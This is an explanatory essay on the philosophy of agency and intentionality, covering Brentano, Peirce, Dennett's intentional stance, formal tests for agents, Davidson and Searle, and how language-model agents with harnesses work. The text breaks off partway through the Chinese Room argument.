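# What Counts as an Agent or Observer: Intentionality, Sign Interpretation and the Boundary between Life, Mind and Machine

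## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An agent is a system that does things, rather than one that things merely happen to. An observer is a system that registers, distinguishes or models something other than itself, and an interpreter takes one thing as a sign of another. Ordinary adults are all three, and a falling rock is none. Philosophers, biologists, computer scientists and semioticians (who study signs) disagree about many of the cases in between, partly because they use different tests for applying the same words.

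Here are four cases. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient. A walker looks at a map, finds the bridge and turns left. A language-model agent, a program that uses a system like the one behind ChatGPT to carry out tasks, receives an instruction to repair faulty software. It opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, gets an error message and changes a different line.

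Each of these systems has an inner state that varies with something outside it and affects what it does next. Having such a state therefore cannot be what separates the walker from the thermostat, if anything does. The bacterium may belong with the walker because it is alive and has to feed itself, or the software may because it handles words and carries out plans. It may also be that none of the others belong with the walker. A plant that bends towards the light and a company that signs a contract are no easier to place.

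### Aboutness, original and borrowed

The walker's belief that the bridge is on the left is about the bridge, while the bridge itself is not about anything. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, and *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines it as "aboutness". The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object", so that in love something is loved and in judgment something is affirmed or denied. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it."

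The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three claims in that passage. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have a peculiar status, which Brentano called intentional inexistence. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, are directed at things in this way. The third claim matters most here because, if Brentano was right, a bacterium or a machine can have states about the world only if it has a mind.

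Aboutness is an odd relation because a thought can be about something that does not exist. Children believe in Santa Claus, and a person can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one, but nobody can kick a ball that does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how the thing is described. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones therefore sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can hope that Jones will marry into the family without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

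These oddities make error possible. The walker can believe in a bridge that a flood has carried off, whereas smoke cannot be mistaken about fire because it is only an effect of it. Anyone who credits a simple organism or a device with states about the world therefore needs to explain what it would mean for those states to be wrong, which turns out to be hard.

Intentionality in this sense means aboutness, although the word has also been used for doing something on purpose. Jeremy Bentham used it to distinguish intentional acts from unintentional ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Intentionality*, and Edmund Husserl later revived it for Brentano's idea. Intentions have aboutness, but so do beliefs, fears and hopes. Someone lying awake in fear of burglars has a fear that is about burglars, but isn't doing anything on purpose.

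The map is also about the bridge, but it seems to get its aboutness from people. The lines on the paper match the layout of the town, a relation that 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) calls isomorphism. Matching is not enough for representation, since the town also matches the map but does not represent it. Cracks in dried mud might by chance match the town's streets too, but the mud would not be a map unless people made it or used it to find their way. Philosophers therefore say that the map has *derived* intentionality, aboutness that comes from its makers and users, and that the walker's thoughts have *original* intentionality, aboutness they have by themselves.

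Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a vending machine that takes American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state. If a worthless slug triggers the same state, that counts as a mistake, but only because the owners want quarters. American mints for some years struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, the state is correct when a quarter-balboa triggers it and mistaken when an American quarter does, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The thermostat seems similar, since its "too cold" signal is right or wrong relative to what somebody wanted from the heating.

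The distinction between original and derived intentionality describes two ways of being about something. It does not settle which things have which kind, so it does not rule out original intentionality in an artefact. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. They report the common reaction that this is still a tool, whose answers have meaning only through the people who use it, and call this theme persuasive but not really an argument. Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two kinds, arguing that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

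### Signs, objects and interpretants

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce approached meaning through signs. Suppose a walker sees smoke behind a hill and concludes that something is burning. In Peirce's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* sets out, the smoke is the sign, the fire is its object, and the walker's understanding that there is a fire is the interpretant, Peirce's distinctive addition. Fire causes smoke whether or not anyone is there, but for Peirce the smoke signifies fire only when it is interpreted. This process is called semiosis.

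The interpretant is what a sign produces in the interpreter, not the interpreter itself, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) points out. It can also serve as a sign. For example, the walker shouts "Fire!", and a companion who hears it reaches for a phone, continuing the chain. In the 1860s Peirce thought that every sign must lead to another in this way, without end, but the idea became less prominent in his later writings.

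How much an interpreter must resemble a person is open to dispute. One of Peirce's definitions describes the interpretant as an effect "upon a person". In another, which *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, a sign "stands to somebody for something" and creates a further sign in that person's mind. Taken literally, these definitions imply that the bacterium responds to causes but not to signs. But one can keep Peirce's three-part structure and allow the effect to be something other than a thought, and Kennington already counts what signals mean to non-human organisms among the questions of semiotics. It is harder to say whether the noise of a smoke alarm is an interpretant of the smoke or only the next event in a series of causes. Semioticians disagree about where to place the semiotic threshold, the boundary below which there are causes but no signs.

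Peirce also sorted signs by what ties them to their objects:

- An icon shares some quality with its object, as a drawing of flames on a warning label does.
- An index has a physical or causal connection with its object, as smoke has with fire.
- A symbol depends on a convention or habit, as the word "fire" does.

By 1903 Peirce doubted that many signs were purely icons, indices or symbols. A town map has an iconic layout and symbolic street names. If the map is fixed to a wall, its "you are here" arrow is an index, because the arrow becomes wrong if someone moves the map. This mixture matters for machines that process text, because words are mainly symbols, and the convention that links the word "fire" to fire is shared by people who have also experienced smoke and heat.

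### How a language-model agent works

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model, a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights, takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability, p(next token | all tokens so far), for every token that could come next. In training, the builders run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty grows as p falls. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

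The builders then train the model further, usually starting with examples of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a series of steps, something scores the result, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may come from human judges, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. After this stage, "it predicts the next word" is still true of how the model runs, but it doesn't fully explain the probabilities, which now also reflect what earned a high score.

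None of this yet opens a file or sends a message. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the missing part as an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary computer code around the model. In the software-repair case it works roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a text with the user's instruction, some standing rules and a list of the available tools, and passes it to the model.
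2. The model returns more text, which may include a request in a fixed format to run the tests.
3. The harness recognises the request, runs the tests and adds the error message to the text.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer text, and repeats the cycle until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

The model keeps no memory between calls. Information persists through the task only because the harness stores it and feeds it back. Asking about the model is therefore different from asking about the combination of model, harness and tools. The model alone turns text into more text, while the combination changes files and reacts to the results. "Language-model agent" here means the combination.

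### "Agent" in computer science

Engineers readily call such systems agents, and by their own definitions they are right. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. A pocket calculator qualifies, since one can view it as choosing to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", though Russell and Norvig remark that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They treat the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

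Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. Autonomy here means only that the system acts without intervention from people or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour. Any control system can count as an agent under this definition. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat, which has a sensor, two possible signals, two possible actions and a two-line rule connecting them. Wooldridge reserves the term *intelligent agent* for systems that also respond promptly to changes, take the initiative in pursuing goals and interact with other agents.

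Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, define an agent more broadly still, as something that acts in an environment. Their examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries, and they judge an agent solely by how it acts. The section *Agents* in the first edition of their textbook even listed the wind and gravity, and treated whether an agent has preferences as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application.

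Van Duijn and colleagues define agents more narrowly in one respect. Their agents must act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions. An ordinary thermostat does not meet this definition because its rule never changes, however the room responds.

These authors want a term that helps them design and compare systems, and a broad definition does no harm for that purpose. Problems start when the word is used in other contexts. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, documents how far usage has diverged and proposes to grade systems by their degree of "agenticness". Bent avoids the word "agency" because it refers to a being's capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework. Most philosophical accounts concern something closer to that capacity, though not all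 of them require a social or moral framework. Wooldridge's phrase "design objectives" illustrates the difference. The thermostat meets an objective that belongs to whoever designed or installed it, while philosophers want to know when, if ever, an objective belongs to the system.

### Agency, understanding, consciousness and moral status

Arguments about machines and simple organisms often conflate four properties. A system has agency if it does anything, and understanding if the signs it handles mean something to it. It is conscious if there is something "it is like" to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, and it has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake.

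Agency, understanding, consciousness and moral status do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. A clerk who copies out a letter in an unknown language acts without understanding the letter. A newborn baby feels pain and has moral status but does very little that anyone would call acting. A company makes plans and signs contracts, though hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Showing that a language-model agent pursues goals would not show that it is conscious. If it were shown not to be conscious, concluding that its words mean nothing to it would still require a further premise.

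Some philosophers do link intentionality and consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Galen Strawson hold that intentionality derives from consciousness, whereas Fred Dretske and Michael Tye try to explain conscious experience in terms of intentionality. Most philosophers would say that solving one problem does not by itself solve the other. Each of these proposed links needs its own defence.

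### The rival accounts

The main candidates for a test differ in where they look: at behaviour, consciousness, history, bodily organisation or the use of signs.

- For Dennett, an agent is a system whose behaviour one predicts best by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them.
- For Searle and others who put the mind first, only a being with a mind can act or mean anything, and whatever else seems to do so borrows its meaning from minds.
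- For Dretske, Ruth Millikan and their successors, a state gets its content from the information it carries or from its selected function, which is what evolution, or on some views learning, selected it to do.
- For enactivists, who start from how living things maintain themselves, an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, modulates its own dealings with them and does so by norms of its own.
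- For biosemioticians, who study signs in living nature, the interpretation of signs begins with life, well below anything with a brain.
- Theorists of observation ask what it takes to observe, and their answers run from registering a difference, through drawing a distinction, to building a model of something else.

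## Agents as systems best predicted by beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett bases his account of agency on prediction. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot work out its next move from the voltages in its chips, and probably doesn't know its program either. They can still predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces stand and will choose a sensible move. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way, reliably and over a wide range of behaviour.

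### The three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores those details and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

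These predictions are often inexact but still useful. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, and the intentional stance lets a predictor ignore the rest.

The strategy seems to work on too many things. Dennett applies it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning. One could also predict that a lectern in a lecture hall will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit, so the strategy gives us no new prediction.

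A harder problem is that agency now seems to depend on the predictor's ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict it without attributing beliefs to it, and a clever enough observer might be able to predict us the same way. Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. In Dennett's reply, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians foresee every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, even another person's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that, they have missed a fact about the world. On this view, observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

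### Why the patterns are real

Dennett's reply depends on an account of what makes a pattern real, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives one based on compression. Suppose a picture of 900 black and white dots shows five black bars with some random specks. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars, except for these dots" takes fewer if there are not too many exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns, but they could not create one in pure noise by looking for it.

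The main example is the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which every cell is on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. That rule is the entire physics of this world, and applying it predicts everything without error. Yet some groups of cells, called "gliders", crawl across the grid, and from gliders and similar parts one can in principle build a computer of about ten trillion cells that runs a chess program. An observer who knew which shapes stood for which moves could predict the next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The example shows that a pattern of chess-playing can be real even when the physics is completely known.

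The same behavior can contain more than one pattern in this sense. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Their interpretations agree in general but differ in detail, and each allows for some mistakes. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. The loser of that bet may win others, and both may do far better than chance over the long run. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact that settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

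Jerry Fodor disagreed with Dennett, holding that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. Dennett thinks both went further than the evidence. He also distinguishes the intentional stance from astrology, whose followers see patterns too, by pointing out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns. Success in betting is a persuasive test of whether a pattern is real, but if we accept it, there may sometimes be no answer to the question of what a system's goals really are.

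The software-repair agent passes Dennett's test easily. A programmer can predict that it will read the error message and change the line identified there, while nobody could predict this by multiplying out the weights. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object that the "goals" and "beliefs" of such systems are only a way of describing matrix arithmetic and can obscure how the systems work. Dennett's answer to the Martians applies here too, since the pattern can exist even if the arithmetic is the whole mechanism. John Searle would say that no amount of predictable behaviour amounts to understanding. Measurement is needed to determine how goal-directed current models are.

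### Agency without beliefs or intelligence

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define agents without mentioning beliefs at all. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) they start from a system that is part of an environment and initiates a change in it. They accept that this draws no line between a man called Jan and an earthquake. A word that covers both, objects van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, explains no more than "cause" or "force" would. Floridi and Sanders narrow the definition with three criteria:

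- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without an immediate outside cause.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system meets or fails these criteria only relative to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to record. Suppose a program learns to play noughts and crosses. It adapts at the level of its moves, because its play changes with experience, but not at the level of its code, where one fixed procedure updates some stored numbers. An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt at either level. The software-repair agent resembles the noughts-and-crosses program, because its weights stay fixed during the task while its way of working changes after an error message.

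Floridi later argued, in a passage van Lier quotes, that language models have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". When a system acts successfully and predictably, Dennett credits it with beliefs, whereas Floridi concludes that it didn't need beliefs to succeed.

Van Lier doubts that anyone has separated agency from intelligence yet, because ChatGPT produces a meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections. On this view, the agent is the pair, and one of its members, the user, is intelligent. This account fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot, but it fits the software-repair agent less well because, once a person has chosen the task, the agent uses test results to correct its work.

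### Ten choices toward food

If agency is a matter of better prediction, one can try to calculate it. Suppose a creature comes to ten forks in a maze and turns toward food every time. A creature that turned at random would do this with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. A goal-seeker that turns the right way 90% of the time would do it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that the creature had a 0.1 chance of being a goal-seeker and a 0.9 chance of moving at random. Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, then gives

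P(goal-seeker | ten right turns) = (0.1 × 0.35) / (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.975.

Another possibility is a mechanism that has this exact route built in and makes a wrong turn one time in ten. The probability of the ten turns under this hypothesis is also 0.35. If the goal-seeker and the mechanism each start with a probability of 0.1 and chance starts at 0.8, the goal-seeker and the mechanism each end up at about 0.49 after the ten turns. More runs through the same maze won't distinguish the two.

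The objection that this mechanism, like the lectern's beliefs, is made to fit has some force. Ten forks allow 1,024 routes, and if the observer spreads the mechanism's 0.1 evenly over all of them, the mechanisms together predict the actual turns no better than chance. The goal-seeker's probability then returns to 0.975. A built-in route is a serious alternative only if the observer has some independent reason to expect that route, such as evidence that an engineer programmed the creature for this maze. Either way, the verdict depends on which alternatives the observer considers and how much weight they give each.

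Moving the food would help, because if the new route differs from the old one at every fork, the built-in mechanism has a one in ten billion chance of following it. *Grokking the intentional stance* makes the related point that predicting a system in unfamiliar situations requires assumptions about its inner workings in addition to the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a general method. It describes a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. The method averages over the many hypotheses in each class and gives the two classes equal prior probability. The paper tests it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis had one balloon as its goal, while the device hypotheses used only the triangle's last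 move and whatever was in front of it. The results below are values of −ln P, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
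| Changed balloons midway, agents with fixed goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changed balloons midway, agents that can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The method classifies the same path as a device's or an agent's depending on whether the agents it considers can change goals. It gives the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device's, even though neither description predicts that path well, because it allows only these two options.

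Orseau and colleagues also consider admitting every computable device and penalising each only for the length of its description. A device could then contain a complete planning program together with a goal, so describing an agent as a device would add at most a fixed amount to the penalty. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest penalising computing time as well. This recalls the Martians, who had no need to attribute beliefs because they could calculate without effort.

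### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find two faults in the compression approach. There is little behaviour to compress when a system makes a single two-way choice. The approach is also based only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could pass as an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

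Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse chooses a direction, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, left becomes the better choice. The mouse counts as an agent if it learns of the change and switches to left.

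The method can also identify the goal. The mouse's position matters to its choice only because position leads to cheese. If the experimenter cuts that link, changes that affect only position no longer alter the mouse's choice, but changes that affect the cheese's value to the mouse still do.

This test is stricter than moving the food in the maze, because a creature that always turns toward the stronger smell will follow the food to a new place. If the experimenter rebuilds the maze so that turning toward the smell takes the creature away from the food, the creature passes only if it learns to turn the other way.

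An ordinary thermostat does not count as an agent by itself, because if its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat trained software the same way. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces is usually frozen and so is not an agent by itself. The method also has trouble counting agents, since the algorithm assigns all decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot assistant share one goal.

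### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency as a whole. They take an agent to need a boundary, to be the source of its actions, to have a goal and to adapt, and argue that each condition requires a prior choice:

- **Boundary:** a person using a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on the activity.
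- **Source of action:** whether an action originates in the system depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- **Goal:** a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Formally, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may count as adapting and another as the same rule at work.

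Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet observers who agree on a frame can measure it and be wrong about it, and some frames suit a given purpose better than others. They themselves suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Under that rule, we would not attribute a goal to the rock, for the same reason we would not attribute one to the lectern.

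It is less clear that the rule would always pick a single winner. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) For the beliefs, consistency means that the system's state after each new observation must correspond to what Bayes' rule prescribes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that this requirement is formally rather weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent, and questions whether such methods can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents. Dennett allowed for two equally good interpretations of Ella, and the formal work suggests that rival interpretations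 are common unless something beyond consistency, such as predictive gain, narrows them down.

### The thermostat and the lookup table

Dennett grants the thermostat only very minimal beliefs. It has no concept of heat, since the same control unit, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that something is too much or too little. Dennett then imagines giving it a camera to spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without reorganisation, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. Dennett sees "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a person.

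*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of goals is justified when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal gets food in many ways, prompted by different senses, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all those episodes and only those. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because it always closes its switch by the same means, though Dennett's improved version might begin to meet it. The condition seems a sensible addition because it explains why saying that an animal "wants food" adds something to the physiology, while saying that a thermostat "wants warmth" adds almost nothing to the wiring diagram.

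The lookup table is a more serious problem. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no behaviour, actual or potential, is sufficient for intelligence. He first strengthened the view he was attacking. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's, but judges are easy to fool. Block therefore required a capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody ever makes.

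Block then described a machine that meets this standard for an hour. Its programmers list every opening remark a person could type and write one sensible reply to each. For each reply they list every possible next remark, again with one sensible reply, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It converses like an intelligent person, yet Block concludes that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently.

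In *True Believers*, Dennett responds, without naming Block, that making a system slightly more capable tends to multiply its internal complexity, and that the brain, which is finite and compact, has somehow avoided this explosion. A rough calculation supports him. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10^60 possible strings of twenty words, more than there are atoms in the Earth, and the table must contain a reply to each just to handle the first remark of a conversation. *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes a later passage in which Dennett dismisses a later variant of Block's machine as "logically possible" but fantastic.

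This defends the intentional stance as a guide to things that could exist, but not the claim that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way, because that claim must also hold for merely possible machines. Dennett could accept that the table has beliefs, or require that a believer produce its behaviour efficiently, which would concede that inner processing matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, tries to avoid this choice by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

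Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat suggests another answer. The table is fixed, but the people who wrote it would have filled it differently had they expected the replies to have other effects. On this view, the agent would be the table together with those people, which is close to Block's own verdict. A language model differs from the table because it has far too few weights to store a reply to every possible prompt. It has to compute its answers in some way that needs less storage, and Block's argument alone gives no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

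## The view that only a mind can act or mean

Dennett's account begins with an observer making predictions, whereas a more traditional approach begins with the person who acts. Its proponents ask why the walker's turn to the left is an action when a stumble would not be, and they usually answer that the walker has a mind. They hold that the walker really has beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone finds it useful to assume them. In their view, a system without a mind can move but cannot act, and any meaning it seems to carry comes from beings with minds.

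### Acting for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If someone asks a walker "Why did you turn left?" and the walker says "To get to the bridge", the turn was intentional because the answer gives a reason for acting. If the walker says "I didn't realise I had", the question doesn't apply in that sense. It still applies if the answer is "No particular reason", so idle doodling can be intentional. Only a speaker can answer the question, but Anscombe also attributed intentions to animals that cannot express them, such as a cat stalking a bird.

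Donald Davidson called such a reason a "primary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as a belief paired with a desire or other favourable attitude. The walker wants to cross the river and believes that turning left leads to the bridge. This pair justifies the turn by showing why it made sense from the walker's point of view. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that reasons only justify actions in this way and do not cause them. Davidson held that the pair also causes the action. Suppose the walker also wants to avoid a neighbour who lives on the right. Both desires justify turning left, but the walker may have turned only because of the bridge. Something must make that true, and the obvious candidate is that the desire to cross the river caused the turn and the desire to avoid the neighbour did not.

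This became the standard theory of action, on which an action is something that a belief and a desire both justify and cause. Davidson himself found a difficulty with it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do that. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire justify and cause the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The belief and desire must therefore cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

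The standard theory leaves out the thermostat, the plant and the bacterium unless they have beliefs and desires, and includes the dog if it has them. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary agency. For example, the standard theory puts the bacterium in the same class as a falling rock, although swimming towards food seems quite unlike falling.

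### Thought, language and the idea of a mistake

Davidson also argued that only creatures with a language can believe or want anything. *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby. Beliefs depend on how the believer would describe a thing, and nothing the dog does seems to favour one description over another. Even thinking of the oak as a tree would require many other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn.

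Davidson admits that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument is that a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and needs language to have that concept.

Davidson supports the first step with an example of surprise. Someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but this person is surprised only if they recognise that their belief was false. That recognition is a belief about a belief, and it requires the idea that the world may differ from how one believes it to be. Davidson thinks a creature must have several beliefs to have any, and that any creature with enough of them must be capable of such surprise.

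For the second step, Davidson argues that communication provides this idea of objective truth, because two speakers can disagree only about a world they share. He compares communication to measuring distance. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects, but would have to move and take a second sighting to tell how far away they were. In thought, another speaker provides the second sighting. But Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that the idea of objective truth can come only from language.

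People successfully predict what dogs will do by assuming that dogs have beliefs. Davidson accepts this, but points out that an onlooker might also have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour than to say it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The onlooker would be justified but wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who designed the missile. Davidson disagrees here with Dennett, who holds that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour.

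The philosopher Adina Roskies replies that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that Davidson's argument fails on each reading. Its premises are all true only if the meaning shifts partway through, which makes the argument invalid. She adds that the language a thinker needs might be internal, as Jerry Fodor holds, in which case an animal could have beliefs without speaking. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing, and defends the view that animals have simple thoughts. That seems the better conclusion from Malcolm's story. Even if English describes the dog's state too precisely, the dog may still have a belief. A dog that gives up on the oak and tries the maple has corrected a mistake, and Davidson has not shown that the dog must also think of it as a mistake in order to have beliefs.

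If Davidson is right, dogs and week-old infants have no thoughts, but a machine could have them. He does not care what a thinker is made of. In Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, he remarks that learning that Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his opinion of Dennett's mental powers. Two other things matter to him:

- **Breadth:** a chess computer doesn't literally play chess, because playing involves wanting to win, and that takes a general idea of winning, rules and games. A computer that lists a Tuesday flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves unless it knows what a flight is and that Tuesday is a day.
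- **History:** a machine can't mean dogs by "dog" unless its use of the word goes back to dealings with dogs. This is why Davidson rejects Turing's test, in which the judge sees only typed words and never how they connect with things.

Davidson accepts an odd consequence of the second requirement. If lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts, because it would have no history. A language-model agent has much more breadth than a chess program, and the software-repair agent deals directly with files and test results. But if its model learned only from text, its only history with dogs is what people wrote about them.

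### The Chinese Room

John Searle's best-known argument is about what a program can contribute to a mind. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers thought the programs literally understood the stories.

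Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in four steps:

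1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. By following the rules, Searle runs the program. He could do this with any program, because a program specifies only operations on symbols identified by their form.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

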